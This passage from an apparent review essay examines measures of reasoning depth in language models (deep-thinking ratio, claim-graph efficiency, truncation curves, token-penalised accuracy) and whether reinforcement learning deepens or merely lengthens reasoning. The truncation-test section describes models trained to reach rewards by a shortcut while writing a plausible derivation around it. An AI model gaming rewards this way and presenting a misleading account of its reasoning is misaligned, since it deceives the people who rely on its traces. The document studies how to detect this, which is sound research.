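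The deep-thinking ratio's lead over simpler measures is also modest. Self-certainty, which measures how far the model's final predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely, had an average correlation with accuracy of 0.61. Preferring shorter traces gives 0.59, the token-count figure with its sign reversed. That rule beat the ratio in 12 of the 32 combinations. Its correlation was negative in three, all with the larger GPT-OSS model at low effort, where longer traces were more often right. The ratio's correlation was negative in two, the worse being −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024.

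Question difficulty may explain part of the token-count result. Models tend to write more on hard questions and get more of them wrong. If a bin contains traces from different questions, as the description of the method suggests, long traces will have low accuracy even if the extra reasoning helped. The same problem could affect the deep-thinking ratio.

### Density and amount

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a trace's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens, so it doesn't measure the total work in the trace. On one geometry problem in the paper, a correct attempt used 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% (about 710) were deep-thinking tokens. A wrong attempt by the same model used 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% (about 3,850) were deep-thinking tokens, and it ran into a contradiction and ended in a guess. The wrong attempt had a lower ratio but more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens.

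Chen and colleagues warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or modes. When they raised the effort level of GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy went up but its ratio went down, so a developer who chose the effort level with the highest ratio would get the least accurate one. They suggest that at higher effort the model spreads the work over more tokens, each of which needs less revision.

The measure's correlation with accuracy also depends on its settings. On GPQA-Diamond with the smaller GPT-OSS model, lowering the threshold to 0.25 weakened the correlation, while moving the boundary for late layers anywhere between 80% and 95% of the stack left it positive. Changing the distance formula had a much larger effect. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.63 with cosine similarity and −0.70 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The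 researchers attribute the last result to numerical instability. They may be right, but the measure needs more testing before anyone relies on it, because the sign of the correlation depends on the distance formula.

### Selecting answers by the ratio

Choosing among answers to the same question is a fairer test, because difficulty is held constant. In the standard procedure, a model answers a question many times and the most common answer becomes the final one. Chen and colleagues started 48 answers, computed the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, and stopped the half with the lowest ratios. They then took the most common answer among the remaining 24.

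Across two models and four benchmarks, this selective vote was more accurate than the full vote in six of eight cases and equally accurate in the other two, with gains of up to 3.4 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.7%, while token use fell from about 308,000 per problem to 155,000. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the accuracy gain is less than one problem.

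Stopping half the answers early saves tokens, and any other criterion applied after 50 tokens would save about as many. The ratio determines which half to keep. On this benchmark, voting among the shortest half of the answers or the half with the highest self-certainty reached 87.3%, well below the ratio's result. The researchers did not test a random half, which would show how much accuracy the model loses just from having fewer votes. Their compute estimates count only tokens and omit the extra computation of a prediction at each layer, though that should be small over 50 tokens.

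Surprisingly, selecting answers by the ratio over their first 50 tokens gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 94.0% over the whole answer, which averaged about 6,400 tokens. In the paper's sample traces, the opening does little more than restate the problem, so the ratio there can't measure effort in reasoning that the model has not yet written. It may reflect how well the model has understood the question.

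### Focus in a graph of claims

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) measures what a reasoning trace states and how its statements depend on one another. It uses logic puzzles because a program can check each step. Language models extract the individual claims in a trace, such as "there is a tent in row 3, column 4", and link each claim to the earlier ones it follows from. The result is a graph with claims as nodes and inferences as arrows.

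Their measure, reasoning-flow efficiency, describes how concentrated this graph is. An equal amount of weight starts at every claim that has no premises, and each claim passes its weight in equal shares to the claims that follow from it. The entropy H of the weight passing through the claims is low if most of it goes through a few of them. The formula compares H with the number of claims in the trace and the number needed to state the solution:

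efficiency = (log of all claims − H) ÷ (log of all claims − log of solution claims)

Suppose a trace has 64 claims and the solution needs 8. The base-2 logarithms of these counts are 6 and 3. If the weight is spread evenly over all 64 claims, the entropy H is 6 and the efficiency is 0. If it is spread evenly over only 8 claims, H is 3 and the efficiency is 1. An H of 4.5, halfway between, gives an efficiency of 0.5.

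The graphs came from 85 traces in which three open models solved a single type of puzzle, Tents. Overall, efficiency had a correlation of −0.05 with token count, from which Berdoz and colleagues conclude that a trace's length does not indicate its structure. But within DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B the correlation was about −0.40, so longer traces tended to be less focused, while within Kimi K2 it was +0.18. With 20 to 35 traces per model, only the Qwen figure is statistically significant.

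Token count predicted whether the claims in a trace were true better than efficiency did. Its correlation with claim accuracy was −0.58, compared with 0.37 for efficiency. Berdoz and colleagues argue that token count mostly reflects difficulty, since bigger puzzles produce longer traces with more mistakes. But the correlation was also negative among puzzles of the same size, between −0.32 and −0.77, so size can't be the whole explanation. Longer traces also had a higher ratio of claims that checked the solution to claims that led to it (a correlation of 0.53), which accounts for some of the extra text.

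Extraction is another source of error. The researchers inspected 200 of the inferences and found 75.5% fully correct. Most of the faults were missing premises. They report that efficiency varies by only 1.9% between six extracting models, but in their detailed results, the efficiency of Qwen3's traces ranges from 0.15 to 0.29 depending on the extractor.

### Cutting the trace short

A reasoning trace can look careful even if the model had the answer before writing the trace. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The prompt says that the Sydney Opera House is in a country, asks for that country's capital, and tells the model to think step by step. At the question mark, the top prediction read from the model's layers is "Canberra" from layer 25 of 34 onward, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning.

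Truncation tests check for this without examining the model's internals. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a reasoning trace short, make the model answer immediately, and check whether the answer matches the one it gives after the full trace. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turn this into a score for a single trace by cutting it at several points and having the model answer from each. For math problems, they sample five answers per cut and calculate the share that earn the reward. For programming problems, they sample one answer per cut and calculate the share of tests it passes. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of the trace kept.

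A high area under the reward curve means that the model needed little of its written reasoning. For example, a trace cut at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% might give rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. The area is 0.5, so the model needed much of the trace. Rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an area of about 0.98, so the model could have answered almost immediately.

Wang and colleagues designed the test to catch models that reach a reward by a shortcut and write a plausible derivation around it. They trained some models with a planted shortcut and others without one. The area rose sharply in the models that learned the shortcut and stayed flat in the others, while trace length changed similarly in both groups. This is good evidence that the test detects something token count misses, though the conditions were deliberately simple.

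The score is relative to the length of the trace, so useless text at the end raises it. If the model in the first example had doubled its trace by rechecking a finished solution, the area would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the model needed no more reasoning than before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the model's scores on clean questions before and after training. They also found that models depended less on their traces after training on closed-ended questions such as multiple-choice ones, probably because they could guess from the options.

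A simpler variant caps the trace at a fixed number of tokens. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) applied caps from 256 to 4,096 tokens to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On school arithmetic and a set of competition problems, raising the cap above 256 tokens brought little further benefit. This method measures how many tokens the model needs, so padding at the end of the trace can't distort the result.

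### Accuracy with a charge for tokens

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, keep the token count but combine it with accuracy. They call the quality they are after "per-token intelligence", although their score subtracts a penalty from accuracy and doesn't divide by tokens:

score = accuracy in % − 10 × ln(average tokens ÷ 10,000 + 1)

The token count includes both the reasoning trace and the answer. For long outputs, doubling the length lowers the score by nearly 7 points. GPT-5.5 at medium effort got 86.0% of the problems right with an average of 4,692 tokens, for a score of 82.2. At the highest effort it got 90.0% right with 13,271 tokens and scored 81.6. Models with similar accuracy used very different numbers of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting got 82.5% right with 83,585 tokens, about 26 times as many as GPT-5.4 used at medium effort to get 82.0%.

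That gap is probably larger than on ordinary questions, because the 200 problems are those where models' token use varied most. Du and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty, partly so that newer and larger models would rank above older and smaller ones, so the ranking can't serve as independent evidence that larger models reason more concisely. The raw figures do support that conclusion for one family, since Qwen3.5's largest model was three times as accurate as its 9-billion-parameter model and used less than a quarter of the tokens.

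Token counts may sometimes be incomplete. GPT-5.4's reported average on the mathematical problems is 659 tokens at high effort and 4,646 at low effort, with almost the same accuracy. An outsider who sees only the provider's count cannot tell why.

OckScore accounts for the tokens an answer uses, but a high token count doesn't show whether the extra reasoning helped on a given problem. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that success at a higher effort level doesn't show that the extra effort was worth paying for, because the model might have succeeded with less.

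### What happens without a right answer

The studies behind these measures all tested them on tasks where a program or an answer key can decide whether the result is correct.

| Measure | What it captures | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | share of tokens whose prediction settles late | output of every layer, so the model's weights | competition mathematics, multiple-choice science |
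| Reasoning-flow efficiency | how far a trace concentrates on a few claims | full trace, models to extract claims, a program to check them | one logic puzzle |
| Area under the truncation curve | how early in the trace a rewarded answer is available | full trace, control over where it stops, a reward for each answer | mathematics, programming |
| OckScore | accuracy minus a charge for tokens | answers and token counts, so closed models too | mathematics, programming, science |

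Anyone with a model's weights could compute the deep-thinking ratio for a trace on the bus question. To test whether the ratio measures depth, they would need to compare it with experts' ratings of the analysis instead of with accuracy, and Chen and colleagues had no such ratings.

A truncation test would need a judge's score, such as one for coverage, as the reward. But many rubric criteria ask for facts the model already knows, and the model could meet those with no reasoning trace. The area would then be high even if the trace had greatly improved the comparison of diesel and electric buses. A reward based only on the analytical criteria would make a better test, though judges are less reliable on those.

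Reasoning-flow efficiency might even penalize good analysis. In Tents, a line of reasoning that leads nowhere is wasted effort. But on the bus question, a careful adviser might consider hydrogen buses and reject them as too expensive. The claims about hydrogen buses would spread the weight over more of the graph and tend to lower the efficiency, although comparing alternatives is part of analytical depth.

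*InfoOrgBench* (2026) comes closer to open-ended work, though it measures effort only by token count. It tests whether systems can organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens and its average score changed by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7), but the increase in tokens is too small to show much about longer reasoning. On one kind of task, GPT-6.1 Sol used about five times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored 3.2 points higher, while on another it used about four times as many and scored 27.1 points higher.

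## Whether reinforcement learning deepens reasoning or lengthens it

DeepSeek-R1 did much to spread the idea that models trained by reinforcement learning improve because they learn to reason for longer. While DeepSeek-AI trained the first version, R1-Zero, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and its reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward was not based on length. Some traces also contained what became known as an "aha moment", where the model stops, points out a problem and tries another approach.

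This doesn't show what caused what. Perhaps the model learned to check its work, which takes more tokens and produces more right answers. But the training algorithm could also have lengthened the traces for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### How GRPO goes easy on long wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found such a reason in GRPO's formula. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but also divides by the number of tokens.

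Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Both have a reward of 0, so they have the same advantage, say −1. After dividing by length, each token of the short answer gets −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones when the policy can't solve a problem.

For right answers, the division has the opposite effect. A short right answer is reinforced more per token than a long one, so the policy should learn to make right answers shorter. The formula alone doesn't show which effect is stronger. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some evidence from an alternative training method, F-ISFT, which produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained only on right ones.

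Liu and colleagues' corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The latter division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with both the original algorithm and Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

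Under both algorithms, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose, as they had for R1-Zero. Once the reward began to level off, answers kept growing with ordinary GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test questions were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. So some of the growth seems to accompany real improvement, and some comes from ordinary GRPO itself.

The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to the division by length alone. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison only on small models, and they claim only that the bias may have contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's traces. The problem also occurs in code for PPO, the older method. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but all five open-source implementations they examined do. Several groups that reproduced the growth in traces had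 used such code.

The bias does not seem to distort every result obtained with GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones and found the same pattern of performance with the corrected algorithm as with the original.

### What the base model could already do

Reinforcement learning may contribute less to the "aha moment" than it appears to. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero. The base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", and sometimes went back to verify a step. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers with such passages were not necessarily more accurate than those without them.

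A low measured starting point can also make training look more effective than it is. Researchers usually wrap each question in a template, a fixed text that tells the model how to respond. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks without a template, but only 7.9% with the one used for R1-Zero. Given suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% whichever template it started with. That is about 32 points above the score with the R1-Zero template, but only about 7 above the score without a template. Most of the 32-point gain therefore came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

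When the template suited the model, the choice of training problems mattered surprisingly little. With Qwen's own template, training on primary-school word problems gave the best final result, nearly doubling accuracy on the much harder test questions. The model can't have learned competition mathematics from those problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that training reinforced correct reasoning the model was already capable of.

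*Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it must have brought out something already in the model. This may have been the model's habit of reasoning in program code, which became more frequent during training. The paper attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which in practice favoured what the model already tended to write.

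Liu and colleagues got a gain nearly as large as those 21 points just by leaving out Qwen's template, which raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 50.6% to 69.0%. Spurious rewards mostly failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, so the result is a reason for caution about experiments on Qwen models, not evidence that rewards don't matter in general. Llama-3.2-3B hardly improved even with correct rewards until it had further pretraining on mathematical text.

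### Testing for new ability with pass@k

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the untrained model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem X on 30% of attempts and problem Y on 2%. After training, it solves X on 90% of attempts and Y practically never. These are the averages over the two problems:

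| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 200 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems. GRPO could plausibly produce this outcome. With 16 answers per group, the base model would get every answer to Y wrong about 72% of the time, and when all the answers in a group fail, their advantages are zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. Training on X also makes the policy concentrate on approaches that work for X.

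*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reports that models trained on checkable answers beat their base models at small values of k, the number of attempts per problem, but fell behind them at large ones. The tests covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and used several model families and training algorithms. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, which suggests that training had made good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did introduce new patterns.

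One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where the code has to work.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write every correct solution. But a solution it would find once in a billion attempts is of no practical use. If training raises that rate to one in ten, it seems reasonable to call this a new ability, even though the base model could in principle have written the same text. It is therefore useful to compare the two models over numbers of attempts that someone could realistically make.

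*ProRL* (2025) challenges the result on those terms. NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. They report that it beat its base model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the base model failed at every attempt. The debate continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) took the opposite side from Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones. This could help with problems like Y, because a policy that first learns to solve easier problems related to Y may begin to solve Y often enough to earn a reward.

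The two sides' results are compatible. A short run on familiar mathematics may only make the base model's existing solutions more frequent, while a long run on varied or carefully ordered problems may produce solutions that the base model would almost never find. There is therefore little support for the claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model. A rise in first-attempt accuracy fits either account, so it doesn't show how much of a particular model's improvement is new.

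For a city asking about electric buses, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because the city reads only one answer. If the base model writes a good analysis once in 50 attempts and the trained model does so half the time, training has made the model far more useful, whether or not it has learned anything. A program can pick out the one right answer in 50 to a mathematics problem, but somebody would have to read all 50 bus analyses or trust a judge to choose.

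### When longer thinking lowered accuracy

More reasoning doesn't always help, even on questions with a right answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Two of the three benchmarks use dialogues and everyday situations. The third, HiToM, uses stories in which people move objects and sometimes deceive each other. Its hardest questions involve four levels of belief, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks the pumpkin is.

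The cleanest comparisons use Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Trace | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

The trace helped both models on ToMBench and hurt both on ToMATO. On HiToM it helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. It also changed which questions the models got right. On the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B solved 49 only with a trace, 39 only without one, and 58 both with and without one.

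On the theory-of-mind benchmark HiToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on the benchmark were mostly long, with a peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning on such questions is harmful. They suggest that a model can check intermediate steps and build on them in mathematics, whereas in theory of mind it may abandon a correct first impression as it keeps reasoning.

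Some of DeepSeek-R1's errors may be traces that the output limit cut off before the model could answer. Outputs were limited to 2,048 tokens wherever the setting was adjustable. That is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, and the errors are concentrated at about that length. Higher effort would make such cutoffs more common.

The same explanation could account for much of the benefit of stopping early. When the researchers ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above both of its ordinary modes. But a model stopped at that point can't run out of space before answering. Stopping a trace once "wait" had appeared too often raised one distilled model from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM, but on ToMBench it barely changed most models' scores and lowered one by 3 points.

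The limit is a weaker explanation for the ToMATO results, because length and error were less closely linked there. Yet the model without a reasoning trace scored higher in every pair that Gong and colleagues compared, including DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1 (78.2% to 74.9%). Reasoning can still help on these questions, since asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its accuracy on HiToM from 66.5% to 72.3%, with much shorter outputs than DeepSeek-R1's.

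A multiple-choice test can also make a model's reasoning look worse than it would on an open question. Removing the answer options from HiToM raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with a reasoning trace from 48.1% to 62.9%, though Qwen3-8B without a trace got worse. When given options, the reasoning models often went through the list trying to justify each one, whereas without options they followed the story.

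### Traces that vanished and traces that kept growing

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that can process audio recordings, to answer multiple-choice questions about sounds, music and speech. Accuracy rose while the reasoning traces disappeared, which should not happen if reinforcement learning improves models by making them think longer.

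One version was rewarded only for giving the right answer in the right format. A second was also rewarded for meeting a rubric's criteria in its reasoning trace. For a recording of footsteps in an open field, for instance, the criteria included identifying the crunch of dry vegetation and explaining why the place was a field and not a wood. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the recording as input and wrote new criteria during training. The system dropped any criterion that every answer in a group passed or every answer failed. A third version added a penalty for long traces.

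| Reward | Trace length during training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Right answer and format | fell to almost nothing | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| With rubric for the trace | kept growing, became unstable | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| With rubric and length penalty | stable | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

Under the first reward, accuracy on the MMAU benchmark rose by 10 points while the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning, by contrast, grew longer as its accuracy improved. Competition problems need intermediate calculations, whereas a model can often recognise a sound without explaining how. Whether traces grow seems to depend on the task and the reward, so growth isn't a general sign that training is working.

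The rubric reward made traces longer for the same reason that coverage rewards lengthen answers. The penalty subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every 256 tokens. Meeting a criterion with a fifth of the rubric's weight added 0.1, so it raised the net reward only if it took fewer than about 170 extra tokens.

With the penalty, accuracy was about a point higher on MMAR and slightly less than a point higher on the other two benchmarks. These differences are small, given that MMAU and MMAR have 1,000 questions each and the results appear to come from single runs. Still, the extra text brought no visible benefit. On written tasks, QGLAS, which gives a length bonus only to answers that are already good, also shortened outputs without lowering average quality.

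Yu and colleagues give an example in which rewarding the trace seems to have improved the reasoning. An uncle imitates Superman, his nephew corrects him, and the uncle replies, "Thank you, I've been practicing a lot." Asked why he says this, the model trained only on right answers replies in one sentence that he wants to explain his imitation. The model trained with the rubric goes through the conversation and correctly concludes that the uncle has mistaken the correction for praise.

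The scores suggest that such cases are not typical. On MMSU, which scores perception and reasoning separately, the full method raised perception from the base model's 42.5% to 52.8%, but reasoning only from 79.8% to 80.5%. Most of the improvement was in recognizing what was in the recording. The rubric may have rewarded this, as many of its criteria called for citing specific sounds. Reasoning also had less room to improve.

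The method also depended on a good judge. When a weaker model, GPT-audio-1.5, wrote and applied the criteria, accuracy fell below that of the model trained without a rubric.

### Thinking before an open-ended answer

All of these experiments score a final result that can be right or wrong. None includes the most direct test of whether reasoning improves analysis, which would be to have the same model answer open questions with its reasoning trace on and off, or at several trace lengths, and score the answers separately for completeness and depth.

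Goel and colleagues' research plans come closest, because the word limit applied to the plans but not to the traces, so training could have improved the plans by improving the reasoning before them. But the experts compared plans from before and after training, not plans written with and without a trace. The model may instead have learned what a good plan contains without relying more on its trace.

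The results from mathematics and theory of mind do not predict how the test would come out. Advice on electric buses needs some calculation, such as working out the mileage at which a bus pays for itself, and a trace should help with that. It also needs judgement that nobody can check step by step, such as how much weight to give a future fall in battery prices. There, a longer trace might turn up a consideration the model would otherwise miss, or it might lead the model to abandon a sensible view.

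Scoring would be difficult too. Gong and colleagues had models reason before seeing the answer options and then choose the closest one. This helped on HiToM, where each question has one definite answer, but not on the other two benchmarks, where many questions have several defensible answers. One question is why a girl smiles at a friend while they watch other children play. A model reasoned that she might be agreeing to go to the park, which is plausible but was not among the options. Rubrics for open questions can also omit plausible answers, so if longer thinking leads a model to less obvious ideas, a rubric would understate the value of that thinking.
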